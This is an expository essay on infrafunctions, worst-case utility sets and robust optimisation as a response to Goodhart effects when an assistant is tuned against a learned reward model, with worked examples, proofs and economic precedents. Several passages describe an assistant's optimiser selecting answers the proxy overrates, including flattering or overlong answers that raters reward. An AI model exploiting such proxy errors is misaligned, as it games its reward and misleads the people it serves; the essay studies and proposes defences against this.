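# Infrafunctions and robust optimisation as responses to proxy error

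## Why does maximising an approximate utility go wrong?

Robust optimisation means choosing a plan that still works if the planner's model is wrong in some way that the evidence allows. Infrafunctions apply the same idea to goals. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* (Appel, 2023) defines them as a generalisation of the ordinary utility function, in which an agent plans for the worst case among several goals it might have. The economist Charles Goodhart described the problem that makes this caution attractive in 1975, when he remarked that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The popular version, known as Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. For example, schools that aim at test scores may raise the scores without teaching pupils more.

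### A running example and its notation

Suppose a company wants an assistant to answer people's questions in ways that do them good. Each question has a vast number of possible answers, and each complete answer x is an option. The true utility, V(x), is how much good x actually does. Nobody can compute V, so the company pays people to rate answers. The rating a person would give x is the proxy, U(x). Because ratings take time and money, the company collects a limited number of them and fits a model that predicts a rating for any answer. This model, F(x), is the point estimate, a single function that serves as the best available approximation. The company then adjusts the assistant until its answers score highly on F. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

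An assistant may give different answers to the same question. A lottery, written μ, is a probability distribution over options, and μ(f) is the expected value of a function f under μ, which is the sum of each option's value times its probability. If μ produces answer A seven times in ten and answer B otherwise, and F(A) is 10 while F(B) is 0, then μ(F) is 7. An average cannot exceed the largest number that goes into it, so no lottery scores higher on F than the single best option does. Appel states the consequence as a proposition, that a lottery is optimal for a utility function only if every option in it is optimal. Maximising μ(F) therefore means choosing only the options that score highest on F, which is a problem if F is least reliable for those options.

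It is hard to tell from the usual checks whether F is unreliable on strange answers. Let the reference distribution ν be a fixed lottery that represents ordinary behaviour, in this case the answers that human writers give. The company can draw answers from ν, collect fresh ratings for them and compare these with F. A small average gap is reassuring evidence about ordinary answers but weak evidence about strange ones. If ν produces an answer once in a million draws and F overrates it by 1,000 points, that answer adds only 0.001 to the average error, but a search for the highest value of F will select it.

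### The optimiser's curse

Even small, unbiased errors can cause trouble. Even if the estimate for every option is right on average, choosing the option with the highest estimate favours options whose errors happen to be positive. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that a decision-maker who always chooses this way should expect to be disappointed.

Their simplest case has options that are all truly worth 0, with estimates that carry independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1. The chooser takes the highest estimate, so the overstatement is just the largest of the errors. Smith and Winkler's figures, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces, put its average at 0.85 for three options and 1.54 for ten. For larger numbers there is an exact expression. If C(x) is the probability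 that one error falls below x, then all n errors fall below x with probability C(x) to the power n. The average of the largest is therefore

n ∫ x · C(x)ⁿ⁻¹ · c(x) dx,

where c is the bell curve itself. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the integral in a more general form. Evaluated numerically, it comes to about 2.51 for 100 options and 3.24 for 1,000. The growth is slow. An approximation from Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, puts a million options at about 4.87. All these figures are in units of the standard deviation, so estimates that are twice as noisy double them.

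The bell curve is a convenience here, and the curse does not depend on it. Ben-Haim gives a proof that takes three lines. Let a be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best. Then

F(a) − V(a) ≥ F(a) − V(b) ≥ F(b) − V(b).

The first step holds because V(b) is at least V(a), and the second because F(a) is at least F(b). The estimates are unbiased, so the right-hand side averages zero and the overstatement on the left averages at least zero. The proof does not assume that the estimates are normally distributed or independent.

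The size of the curse depends on such details. It shrinks when the options differ a great deal in true value, because the best option then tends to have the highest estimate. (The original paper's numbers for this case came from a faulty simulation. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction replaced them, and the pattern held.) It also shrinks when the errors are positively correlated. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times in four, and the better-looking option overstates its value by half a point on average. If the errors are always the same, the average overstatement is zero. A rater who scores every answer too high by the same amount doesn't change which answer is chosen.

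Overstatement also does not cause a loss by itself. If every option is worth 0, the chooser is disappointed but could not have done better. The loss appears once some options are harder to judge than others. Suppose the worthless options are joined by one that is worth 2 and whose estimate is exact. For the assistant, this might be a plain answer of a kind that raters have seen thousands of times, competing with odd answers for which F is guesswork.

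| Worthless options in the search | Average overstatement of the best-looking one | Chance that it beats the sure option worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 21% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | over 99.9% |

With ten worthless alternatives, the chooser obtains an average true value of about 1.6. This falls to 0.2 with a hundred and almost zero with a thousand. The drop comes from considering more options, since the estimates are no worse in the last row than in the first.

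### Regressional and extremal Goodhart

A Goodhart effect is a loss of true value caused by selecting options for a high proxy score. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines the term statistically, as a collapse of the relationship between goal and proxy under optimisation, and sorts the causes into four types. Two of these, the regressional and the extremal, require only selection on an imperfect score.

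Regressional Goodhart is a more general form of the optimiser's curse. The proxy equals the true utility plus noise, U = V + X, so a high U is partly due to a high V and partly due to a high X. If V and X are independent and normal with mean zero and the same spread, an answer with a proxy score of 4 has a true value of 2 on average. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2018), a summary of the taxonomy, uses basketball as its example. Height helps a player, but the best player is only 6'3", and a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably not play as well. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that this effect "cannot be avoided" with any inexact measure, but it is often mild. In the normal case, a higher score still means a higher true value on average, though the increase is smaller than the score suggests. How far this holds in other cases depends on how often very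 large errors occur.

In extremal Goodhart, the relationship between proxy and goal changes where the proxy is very high. For example, wind speed and altitude follow one relationship in the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere, and another above it. Someone who learned the first relationship perfectly and used altitude to find the strongest wind would go wrong once they searched above that layer. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a change of regime. They distinguish it from cases where a single relationship holds throughout but the model of it is too simple, as when a straight line fits well because the higher-order terms are small in the range observed so far.

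The assistant can fail in this second way. Suppose that raters have seen only answers of up to one page, and that the true value of an answer d pages long is d − 0.1d². The straight line F = d is never off by more than 0.1 over that range, so a company could reasonably accept it. But at ten pages the line gives 10 when the true value is 0, and at twenty pages it gives 20 when the true value is −20. There is no noise in this example, and collecting more ratings of one-page answers would do very little to reveal the mistake. The top-scoring option here is the worst one available, whereas with the basketball players it was still a sensible bet.

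Selection alone does not produce the other two types. Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the proxy without acting through the goal, as when a teacher alters the marks. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when another agent with its own aims exploits the fact that the outcome depends on the proxy.

### Two layers of error

The company's optimiser never touches U. It works on F, so the proxy error that matters is the whole distance from F to V, and this has two parts:

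F(x) − V(x) = [F(x) − U(x)] + [U(x) − V(x)].

The second bracket is the error in the ratings themselves. People may reward an answer that flatters them or sounds confident, and a perfect prediction of their ratings would reproduce that bias. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, argues that this kind of error is enough to do serious harm even without noise. He also distinguishes true utility from proxy utility, but attributes the harm to features that the proxy omits. Because resources are limited, maximising the proxy drives every omitted feature down to its lowest possible level. If an omitted feature matters so much that any world with the least possible amount of it is worse than the status quo, then maximising any fixed proxy that omits it leads to an outcome worse than the status quo.

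Neth gives a small example with two goods, happiness x and beauty y, which count equally and share a budget of 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Starting from 3 units of each, an optimiser that maximises only happiness ends with about 4.25 units of it and no beauty, so the total falls from 6 to about 4.25. Starting from 2 units of each, it ends at the same place, but the total rises slightly, from 4 to about 4.25. Whether optimisation does harm therefore depends on the starting point. The results cover only where optimisation ends up, not how quickly it gets there. They also show that the optimiser's curse is only part of the problem, since the example involves no overestimate of a noisy quantity. Neth adds that using several proxies at once is not a complete solution, because they may all miss the same unmeasured feature.

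The first bracket, F − U, is the learning error. It can produce a Goodhart effect even when the ratings are flawless. In the example of the overlong answers, the raters' judgement may have been perfect, with U equal to V at every length. But they were never shown a twenty-page answer, which they would have marked down, so F kept rising linearly with length. Learning error can also be regressional. If raters would score a thousand answers identically, F ranks one of them first only because of its fitting error, which is about 3.24 standard deviations on average.

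When both layers contain error, picking the highest-scoring option favours errors from both. Suppose each layer adds independent normal error with standard deviation 1 to the scores of a thousand options that are all truly worth 0. The combined error has a standard deviation of about 1.41, and the winning option's score exceeds its true value by about 4.58 on average, with half of the excess coming from each layer. More ratings, spread over more kinds of answer, reduce the distance between F and U but not the distance between U and V. To reduce the latter, the company would need better raters or a better question to ask them.

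Smith and Winkler's remedy for the curse is a Bayesian correction, which needs prior probabilities for the true values. In the lecture *The Optimizer's Curse* (2024), Ben-Haim asks where these would come from. That is a fair question for answers unlike any that people have rated. The company may know only that several functions fit its ratings about equally well, including the straight line, on which longer answers are always better, and the curve, on which they eventually do harm. A set of possibilities with no probabilities attached is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. The functions that the company still treats as possibly true make up its uncertainty set. The proposal is to stop maximising the expected value of F and instead maximise the lowest expected value that any function in the uncertainty set gives to a lottery.

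## What is an infrafunction?

An infrafunction, written Φ, is this worst-case expected value treated as a score on lotteries. Appel also describes it without reference to a set of utility functions, as any score on lotteries with a certain shape, and proves that the two descriptions are equivalent. A designer can therefore derive a cautious score from a set of plausible utility functions, or start with a cautious score and ask what uncertainty would justify it.

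### Two answers and three candidate utilities

Suppose the assistant can give a long answer, a, or a short answer, b, and that three utility functions fit the company's ratings equally well. Each function is a pair of numbers, the value of the long answer followed by the value of the short one. Under (10, 8), both answers help. Under (2, 8), readers get lost in the long answer. Under (10, 3), the short answer leaves out something readers need.

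The worst case is 2 if the assistant always gives a and 3 if it always gives b. If it gives a with probability p and b otherwise, its expected value is 8 + 2p under (10, 8), 8 − 6p under (2, 8) and 3 + 7p under (10, 3).

| Probability of a | Under (10, 8) | Under (2, 8) | Under (10, 3) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| 5/13 | 8.77 | 5.69 | 5.69 | 5.69 |
| 1/2 | 9 | 5 | 6.5 | 5 |
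| 1 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 2 |

The worst case is highest when 8 − 6p = 3 + 7p, at p = 5/13. The assistant then guarantees an expected value of 74/13, or about 5.69, nearly twice what it can guarantee by always giving the same answer.

No lottery can guarantee an expected value above 74/13. Averaging (2, 8) and (10, 3) with weights 7/13 and 6/13 gives both answers a value of 74/13, so every lottery has that expected value under the average. A lottery guarantees only the lower of its expected values under (2, 8) and (10, 3), which can't exceed their weighted average.

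Mixing isn't always the best policy under an infrafunction. If new ratings ruled out (2, 8), the long answer would guarantee a score of 10, and the assistant should always give it. Mixing helps in the original case because each answer gets a low score from the function that gives the other a high score.

### Why an ordinary utility function gives no reason to mix

The rule that an optimal lottery contains only optimal options is Appel's Proposition 1, and its proof is short. Let f be an ordinary utility function and M its highest value. Suppose a lottery μ puts probability ε on options that fall short of M by at least d, where ε and d are both positive. Nothing else in the lottery can be worth more than M, so

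μ(f) ≤ M − εd.

If the best single option has utility M, then a lottery μ that gives any probability to a worse option has an average utility below M, so μ is not optimal. If every option in the lottery is worth M, the average is also M. An agent with an ordinary utility function may therefore randomise between equally good options, but it never gains by doing so.

When plotted against p, an ordinary utility function's score is a straight line, which is highest at one end unless it is flat. An infrafunction's score is the worst case over several such lines, so it follows whichever line is lowest at each point. In the example, it rises from 3 to 5.69 and then falls to 2, so its peak is between the ends.

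Appel cares about this because several proposals for safer agents, including quantilizers, rely on randomising, and an agent with an ordinary utility function would have a reason to stop randomising.

### The minimum for each option and the minimum for the whole lottery

A simpler way to be cautious is to take the lowest value that any candidate assigns to each option. In the example, this gives m = (2, 3). But m is an ordinary utility function, so Proposition 1 applies. Under m, a lottery scores 3 − p, which is highest when the assistant always gives b. The lottery that guaranteed 5.69 scores only 34/13, or about 2.62.

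Taking the minimum option by option is at least as pessimistic as taking it for the whole lottery. Since m(x) is at most f(x) for every option x and every candidate f, the expected value μ(m) is at most μ(f) for every f, and so at most Φ(μ). The two scores agree when the lottery contains only one option. They differ on mixtures of the long and short answers because m takes its low score for the long answer from one candidate and its low score for the short answer from another, and no candidate on the list gives both low scores.

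Economists have long argued over whether a coin flip can reduce uncertainty in this way. Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment involves an urn of red and black balls in unknown proportions. People tend to prefer a bet with known even odds to a bet on either colour. Howard Raiffa objected that they could flip a coin to decide which colour to bet on, which gives them an even chance whatever the urn holds. Saito (2011), in *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, answers that once the coin has landed, the person still holds a bet on one colour at unknown odds. His formula for how people value such gambles is a weighted sum of two minimums, one over the whole lottery and one for each bet separately. He cites an experiment by Dominiak and Schnedler in which some people who disliked unknown odds valued the coin flip, some were indifferent to it and some preferred to avoid it.

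That evidence concerns how people feel about randomising. For proxy error, the question is whether the true utility could depend on the draw. Normally it can't, because the random number that selects an answer doesn't change what is good for readers. A single V therefore applies to the whole lottery, so the lottery-wide minimum is the right lower bound on expected true value. The option-by-option minimum would be right if an opponent could see which answer the assistant gives before choosing how to exploit it. Ke and Zhang (2020), in *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, model a mixture of these cases, in which nature settles some of the uncertainty before the person moves and some afterwards, and randomising removes only part of the problem.

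Saito's point does apply to a single use. If V is (2, 8) and the draw produces the long answer, that reader gets 2. The floor of 5.69 applies only to the expected value. But if the assistant answers thousands of similar questions with a fresh draw each time, and the same V applies to them all, the average true value of its answers is very unlikely to fall much below that floor.

### The two definitions in full

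Appel assumes that the set of options, X, is a compact metric space. This means that a distance is defined between options and that every infinite sequence of options has a subsequence that converges to an option in X. Examples include any finite set and the range of answer lengths from 0 to 20 pages. Under the first definition, an infrafunction is a concave, upper-semicontinuous score Φ that assigns each lottery on X a real number or −∞.

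**Concave** means that a mixture of two lotteries scores at least the average of their scores:

Φ(tμ + (1 − t)ν) ≥ tΦ(μ) + (1 − t)Φ(ν)

for any lotteries μ and ν and any t between 0 and 1. An ordinary expected value satisfies this with equality.

**Upper-semicontinuous** means that when a sequence of lotteries approaches a limit, the limit scores at least as high as the value their scores approach. The score may jump up at the limit but not down. For example, the probability that an answer is exactly ten pages long is an upper-semicontinuous score. Answers of 10.1, 10.01 and 10.001 pages all score 0, and the answer they approach scores 1. By contrast, suppose that shorter answers always score higher, except that an empty answer scores nothing. Then no answer is best, because for every non-empty answer there is a shorter one that scores higher. Upper-semicontinuity rules this out, so some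 lottery achieves the highest score.

On the second definition, an infrafunction is a non-empty set S of continuous functions on X, and the score it gives a lottery is

Φ(μ) = inf μ(f), taken over all f in S.

The infimum, inf, is the greatest number that none of the expected values falls below. It equals the minimum if some function in S has that expected value. The set S must be closed, convex and upper-complete. Closed means that if functions in S approach another continuous function, with the largest gap between them shrinking to zero, S also contains that function. Convex means that S contains every weighted average of its members. Upper-complete means that if S contains f, it also contains every continuous function that is at least as high as f at every option.

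These three requirements make the set unique without changing any lottery's score. An average of two functions never gives a lottery less than the worse of the two does, a higher function is never the worst case, and a limit of functions cannot lower the infimum. In the example, the lists {(10, 8), (2, 8), (10, 3)} and {(2, 8), (10, 3)} agree on every lottery's score, because (10, 8) is never lower than (10, 3). Once filled out, both become the set of all pairs on or above the line segment from (2, 8) to (10, 3). This set records only the ways in which things could be bad. It should not be taken as a literal list of what the company thinks might be true, since it also contains (1000, 1000), which nobody considers plausible.

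A score of −∞ rules an option out. If S contains every pair whose first number is at least 5, then choosing the long answer with certainty scores 5. Any lottery with any chance of the short answer scores −∞, because the second number can be arbitrarily low.

### Why the two definitions match

Appel's Theorem 1, the Fundamental Theorem of Infrafunctions, states that the concave, upper-semicontinuous scores correspond one-to-one with the closed, convex, upper-complete sets. Corrao, Fudenberg and Levine (2023), in *On Concave Functions over Lotteries*, prove a closely related result: a finite-valued score is the infimum of expected values over some family of continuous functions exactly when it is concave and upper-semicontinuous.

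It is easy to show that the score Φ defined by a set S, where Φ(μ) is the infimum of μ(f) over f in S, is concave and upper-semicontinuous. For concavity, take a mixture tμ + (1 − t)ν and any f in S. The expected value of f under the mixture is tμ(f) + (1 − t)ν(f), which is at least tΦ(μ) + (1 − t)Φ(ν). This holds for every f in S, so it holds for the infimum. For upper-semicontinuity, let the lotteries μₙ approach μ, and pick an f in S that is nearly the worst case for μ. Then Φ(μₙ) is at most μₙ(f), which approaches μ(f). Since we can pick f so that μ(f) is as close to Φ(μ) as we like, the limit superior of Φ(μₙ) is at most Φ(μ).

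To go from a score to a set, let S contain every continuous utility function f whose expected value μ(f) is at least the score Φ(μ) for every lottery μ. Converting a score to a set and back returns the original score, and converting a set to a score and back returns the original set. Both proofs use the separating hyperplane theorem. In two dimensions, the theorem is that one can draw a straight line between a closed convex shape and any point outside it.

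Given a score Φ, let v be any number above Φ(μ). The region under the graph of Φ is convex because Φ is concave, and closed because Φ is upper-semicontinuous. The point (μ, v) lies outside this region, so a flat surface passes between them. With two options, a and b, the surface is a straight line above the graph of Φ and below (μ, v). The line's heights at its two ends assign values to a and b, so the line is the expected value of a utility function. That function belongs to S and gives μ an expected value of at most v. Since v can be arbitrarily close to Φ(μ), the infimum over S is exactly Φ(μ).

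In the other direction, we start with a set S and a continuous function g outside it. The theorem gives weights on the options under which g's total is lower than that of every member of S by some margin. None of these weights can be negative. If one were, upper-completeness would let us raise a member of S without limit near that option, which would drive that member's total below g's. Rescaled to add up to one, the weights form a lottery μ with μ(g) below Φ(μ), so g is not in the set we rebuild from the score.

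The proof needs one more step to cover the value −∞. Corrao and colleagues warn that the separation argument they use fails for functions that take infinite values, and they trace an error in an earlier paper to this failure. The separating surface may be vertical at a banned lottery, and a vertical surface does not correspond to any utility function. But it does give a function h whose expected value is at least 0 for every lottery with a finite score and below 0 for the banned one. Adding a large multiple of h to any member g of S gives a function that is still in S, and its expected value at the banned lottery can be made as low as necessary.

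### Does continuity correspond to compactness?

Appel also proposed a refinement, Conjecture 1, that the finite, continuous scores are the ones whose minimal functions form a set with compact closure. A function in S is minimal if no other function in S is at or below it at every option. With finitely many options, compact closure means that the values of the minimal functions stay within fixed bounds.

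A calculation with two options is enough to refute it. Let p now be the probability of b, and let Φ = √p, which is continuous and concave. The minimal functions are the lines that touch this curve from above. The line that touches it at p = s² has the value s/2 at p = 0 and s/2 + 1/(2s) at p = 1, so the minimal functions are

(s/2, s/2 + 1/(2s)) for s in (0, 1].

This is (0.5, 1) for s = 1, (0.05, 5.05) for s = 0.1, and (0.005, 50.005) for s = 0.01. The second number has no upper limit because the slope of √p becomes infinite as p approaches 0, so lines that touch the curve near p = 0 must be extremely steep.

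The converse fails too when there are infinitely many options. For example, the score equal to the probability that an answer is exactly ten pages long is not continuous. The functions in its set are never negative and are at least 1 at ten pages. None of them is minimal, because each can be lowered slightly at lengths close to ten pages. The set of minimal functions is therefore empty, which makes it compact.

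With finitely many options, compactness does correspond to a stronger condition than continuity, namely that the score has limited steepness. The minimal functions are bounded exactly when there is a constant L such that moving a small probability from one option to another never changes the score by more than L times that probability. The tent in the example satisfies this, with a steepest slope of 7.

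Corrao and colleagues studied a different problem, but their examples have the same cause. An early version of their note uses entropy, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is concave and has infinite slope at both ends, where no utility function in the set reaches the infimum. The same happens with √p, because Φ is 0 when the assistant always gives a, but the value of a is above 0 under every function in the set.

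Their main counterexample, the "snowcone", is harder to rule out. It has three outcomes, and each lottery is a point in a triangle, with the best outcome at one corner and the probabilities of the other two measured along the edges that meet there. A circle touches both of these edges. The far arc of the circle scores −1, the corner scores 0, and the score changes linearly along each ray from the corner. This score is continuous and concave. At the point where the circle touches an edge, a utility function that matched the score without dropping below it elsewhere would have to be constant along that edge, because the edge is tangent to the circle there. It would then give the corner −1, which is below the corner's score of 0, so it cannot belong to the set.

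√p is a weaker example in one respect, because it ranks lotteries exactly as p does. Someone who cares only about the ranking can therefore replace it with the ordinary utility function (0, 1). The snowcone has no such substitute. Corrao and colleagues show that its ranking of lotteries can be represented as an infimum of expected utilities but not as a minimum.

An agent can still choose well, because upper-semicontinuity ensures that a best lottery exists. But an algorithm that looks for a worst function at each step could run into trouble, because there may not be one, and the near-worst functions may have enormous values.

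### Sets of beliefs and sets of utilities in economics

Economists had most of these ideas before Appel. In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler studied people who know what they want but not how likely things are. They showed that a person's preferences satisfy a short list of axioms exactly when the person has one utility function and a closed, convex set of probability distributions, and ranks each action by its lowest expected utility over that set. The set is unique unless the person is indifferent between everything. Under the most distinctive axiom, uncertainty aversion, a person who is indifferent between two actions likes a mixture of them at least as much as either.

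Maccheroni (2002), in *Maxmin under risk*, exchanged the roles of belief and value. In his model, the probabilities are known, and the person ranks lotteries by their minimum expected utility over a set of utility functions, as someone unsure what the outcomes are worth might do. This rule is very close to an infrafunction. *Maxmin under risk* is also the paper whose proof contains the error with infinite values, and the snowcone satisfies all of its axioms. The representation still holds if an infimum replaces the minimum.

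Maccheroni assumed that there is a best outcome and that mixing two lotteries with it in the same proportion does not change their ranking. In *Maxmin Expected Utility on a Subjective State Space*, Cerreia-Vioglio (2009) dropped this assumption and required only that preferences be complete, transitive, suitably continuous and convex, meaning that a mixture of two equally good lotteries is at least as good as either. A person with such preferences ranks lotteries by the infimum of G(E, v) over utility functions v, where E is the lottery's expected utility under v and G never decreases as E rises. Maccheroni's model is the special case in which G equals E for the plausible utility functions and is infinite for all others, so the implausible ones are never the worst case.

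His example resembles the one with the two answers. A person is indifferent between x and y, but x may turn out to be worth a lot when y is worth little, or the reverse. A cautious person who expects to pick the wrong one can do better by flipping a coin. Some evidence suggests that people value such mixtures. Cerreia-Vioglio reports that Camerer and Ho reviewed twenty experiments on whether people are indifferent to mixing equally good lotteries. Almost all found consistent violations, and in half of them most of the violations fitted convex preferences.

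Convexity of preferences is a weaker condition than concavity of the score. Concavity requires a mixture to score at least the average of its two parts, while convexity of preferences requires only that it score at least as much as the worse part, a property called quasi-concavity. Economists often need only quasi-concavity because they start from observed choices, which reveal a ranking but not the numbers behind it. For example, *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) studies when a set of observed choices can be completed into a ranking with an upper-semicontinuous, quasi-concave score.

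Appel's theorem therefore adds less to the mathematics than its name suggests, though it makes the set unique by filling it out and allows scores of −∞. Its main contribution is to agent design, where the designer chooses the score. Any concave, upper-semicontinuous score that leads an agent to randomise can now be interpreted as uncertainty about V, and the designer can ask whether that uncertainty is reasonable. Quantilizers, for example, correspond to a simple assumption about the average size of the proxy error. But the set can still be hard to describe. Appel could not identify the uncertainty that leads to softmax, a common rule that picks each option with a probability that grows exponentially with its utility.

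### Infradistributions

The name "infrafunction" comes from infra-Bayesianism. Vanessa Kosoy developed this framework with Appel for agents whose environment may lie outside every hypothesis they can consider, as the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2021) explains. Instead of a single probability distribution, such an agent has an infradistribution, which in the simplest case is a closed, convex set of distributions. The agent values a function f at its lowest expected value under any distribution in the set. For example, if the agent knows that between 30% and 70% of the balls in Ellsberg's urn are red, it values a bet that pays 1 on red at 0.3.

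An expected value μ(f) depends on a distribution μ and a function f, and it is linear in each. An infradistribution consists of a set of distributions and takes a function as input, while an infrafunction consists of a set of functions and takes a distribution. Appel defined infrafunctions by swapping distributions and functions in the existing theory, and the theorem that links sets to concave scores still holds after the swap. Cerreia-Vioglio describes the same relationship in economics when he calls Maccheroni's model the dual of Gilboa and Schmeidler's.

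An agent can face both kinds of uncertainty at once. Suppose the company knows only that the probability of readers finishing a long answer is between 0.5 and 0.9, and that a finished answer is worth between 8 and 12, while an unfinished one is worth nothing. The worst case for the long answer is then 0.5 × 8 = 4. Appel shows that an infrafunction on outcomes, combined with a set of possible distributions over the outcomes of each option, gives an infrafunction on the options, provided that the uncertain link from options to outcomes is continuous in a suitable sense.

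## What does coarsening the utility guarantee?

The definition of an infrafunction doesn't require any connection to true value. A company could take the worst case over functions unrelated to helping readers, and the score would still be concave and upper-semicontinuous. To guarantee anything about true value, the infrafunction must never score a lottery above the lottery's expected true value. An infrafunction with this property is called a coarsening of V.

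### The 2024 proposal

In December 2024, users of LessWrong, an online forum on rationality and AI, were reviewing posts from the previous year. One was *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, listed under Drake Thomas's name in the *voting results for the 2023 review*. The post treats the proxy as the true utility plus independent noise, and examines when selecting for a high proxy score stops producing any true value. One reviewer, apparently Kosoy, who leads a research group on AI alignment theory at ALTER, objected to the assumption of independent noise and suggested, as a less important point, a more realistic model of the optimiser.

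The suggestion describes two optimisers, neither of which has direct access to U. The first learns a function F and maximises it. F is the best approximation to U within some hypothesis class, which is the set of functions the learner can choose from, such as all straight lines. Kosoy remarks that the gap between F and U might produce an additional Goodhart effect. The second optimiser learns an infrafunction Φ that is a coarsening of U, and maximises it.

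The suggestion is only a few lines long and does not define coarsening or prove that the second optimiser would do better. The definition, bounds and examples below are a reconstruction of what the proposal could mean, not Kosoy's own work. They start with coarsenings of V, where the guarantee is simplest, and then turn to coarsenings of U, which are the ones the proposal mentions.

### When does an infrafunction coarsen V?

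An infrafunction Φ coarsens V if

Φ(μ) ≤ μ(V) for every lottery μ.

If V is continuous, this is the same as requiring the uncertainty set S to contain V. If S contains V, the worst-case expected value over S can't exceed the expected value of V. Conversely, the filled-out set contains every continuous function whose expected value is at least Φ(μ) for every μ, so it contains V whenever the inequality holds.

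V does not need to be one of the functions the designer listed. Φ coarsens V as long as some average of the listed functions is nowhere above V. In the earlier example of a long and a short answer, the candidates were (2, 8) and (10, 3). If the true values are (6, 6), neither candidate is correct, but their average is (6, 5.5), which is nowhere above (6, 6), so Φ still coarsens V.

Checking single answers is not enough, however, because Φ can underestimate each answer and still overestimate a mixture of them. Suppose both answers have a true value of 5. Φ scores the long answer at 2 and the short answer at 3, but it scores the mixture that puts probability 5/13 on the long answer at 5.69, although that mixture is also worth 5.

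Coarsenings of the same V can contain very different amounts of information about it. The finest is V itself, with Φ(μ) = μ(V). At the other extreme, a score of −1,000 for every lottery coarsens any utility function that never falls below −1,000, but an optimiser can't use it to choose between answers.

A designer can also combine coarsenings. Suppose two teams each produce an uncertainty set. If both sets contain V, so does their overlap, and the overlap never gives a lower score than either set. If the company trusts only that one of the sets contains V, without knowing which, it can pool them and use the lower of the two scores.

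### The floor under true value

Let μ* be a lottery with the highest score under Φ. If Φ coarsens V, then

μ*(V) ≥ Φ(μ*).

This is just the definition applied to μ*, but it is useful because the optimiser can calculate Φ(μ*) before acting and without knowing V. It also rules out the optimiser's curse, because if no score exceeds the true value, the highest score doesn't either.

The earlier example has one sure answer worth 2 and up to 1,000 worthless ones. A coarsening of V can't score any worthless answer above 0, so if it scores the sure answer at its exact value of 2, the optimiser picks that answer however many worthless ones are added. More generally, adding options never lowers the floor as long as Φ still coarsens V on the larger set, because the optimiser can always keep its old choice.

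All of this depends on Φ being a coarsening. Whether an agent can learn one from noisy ratings is a separate problem, as is what happens if Φ's set leaves out V.

### The regret bound

A floor of 6 is less impressive if another lottery would have been worth 100. The regret against a comparison lottery μ is μ(V) − μ*(V), the true value given up by choosing μ* instead of μ. It splits into three parts:

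μ(V) − μ*(V) = [μ(V) − Φ(μ)] + [Φ(μ) − Φ(μ*)] + [Φ(μ*) − μ*(V)].

The second bracket is never positive, because μ* has the highest score. The third is never positive either, because Φ coarsens V. This leaves

μ(V) − μ*(V) ≤ μ(V) − Φ(μ).

So the optimiser's regret against μ is at most the amount by which Φ undervalues μ. The bound does not depend on errors at the lottery the optimiser chose.

The same steps apply to an optimiser that maximises F. Let a be its choice and b any other option. Then

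V(b) − V(a) ≤ [V(b) − F(b)] + [F(a) − V(a)].

The first bracket is again how much F undervalues the comparison. The second is how much F overrates the option it selected, and no property of F keeps this amount below zero. The second term grows as the search widens, because a wider search is more likely to find an option that F badly overrates.

If F is within ε of V at every option, each bracket is at most ε and the regret is at most 2ε. A company in that position can safely maximise F, and using the lower bound F − ε instead would not change its choice, because subtracting the same amount from every score leaves the ranking unchanged. Coarsening changes the optimiser's choice only when the company is less sure about some options than about others.

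### An example with three answers

Suppose the assistant can give three answers to a question. A is elaborate and of a kind that people have rarely rated, B is standard, and C starts by asking the reader a question. The company has an estimate of each answer's value, with a margin of error that contains the true value.

| Answer | Estimate | Lowest plausible value | Highest plausible value | True value |
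|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 ± 9 | 1 | 19 | 2 |
| B | 8 ± 2 | 6 | 10 | 7 |
| C | 7 ± 3 | 4 | 10 | 9 |

An optimiser that maximises the estimate picks A, which is worth 2. The best answer is C, which is worth 9, so the optimiser's regret is 7. The bound on its regret is 10, made up of 2 for underestimating C and 8 for overestimating A.

The cautious optimiser takes the worst case over every function that stays within the margins. One such function gives all three answers their lowest plausible values at once, so Φ is the expected value of the lower bounds 1, 6 and 4. These lower bounds form an ordinary utility function, so mixing answers has no advantage. The optimiser picks B, with a floor of 6 and a true value of 7. The loss against C is 2, within the bound of 9 − 4 = 5. The loss is smaller than the bound because B's lower bound is 2 higher than C's and B is worth 1 more than its own lower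 bound.

The margins do not have to be independent across options. In the example of overlong answers, the ratings fitted both the line d and the curve d − 0.1d², where d is the length in pages. The curve is never above the line, so an optimiser that takes the worst case over both maximises the curve. It writes five pages, which are worth at least 2.5 under both functions. Suppose the truth lies halfway between, at d − 0.05d². Five pages are then worth 3.75, which is 1.25 less than the best length, ten pages. An optimiser that trusted the line would write twenty pages, the longest answer allowed, which would be worth nothing.

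### The price of caution

The remaining part of the regret bound comes from undervaluing good options. In the example with three answers, the cautious optimiser missed C because C's lower bound was 4, while its true value was 9.

The loss from caution can be much larger. The margins also allow A to be worth 19, B 6 and C 4. If those were the true values, maximising the estimate would pick A and lose nothing, while the cautious optimiser would still pick B and lose 13. The bound holds, but it is weak, since it allows a loss of up to 19 − 1 = 18 here.

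A company that mainly wanted to limit its regret might even prefer A. Its regret from choosing A is at most 9, when A is worth 1 and one of the others is worth 10. Its regret from choosing B can reach 13. The coarsening guarantees the highest floor, but the option with that floor may carry a larger possible regret than another option.

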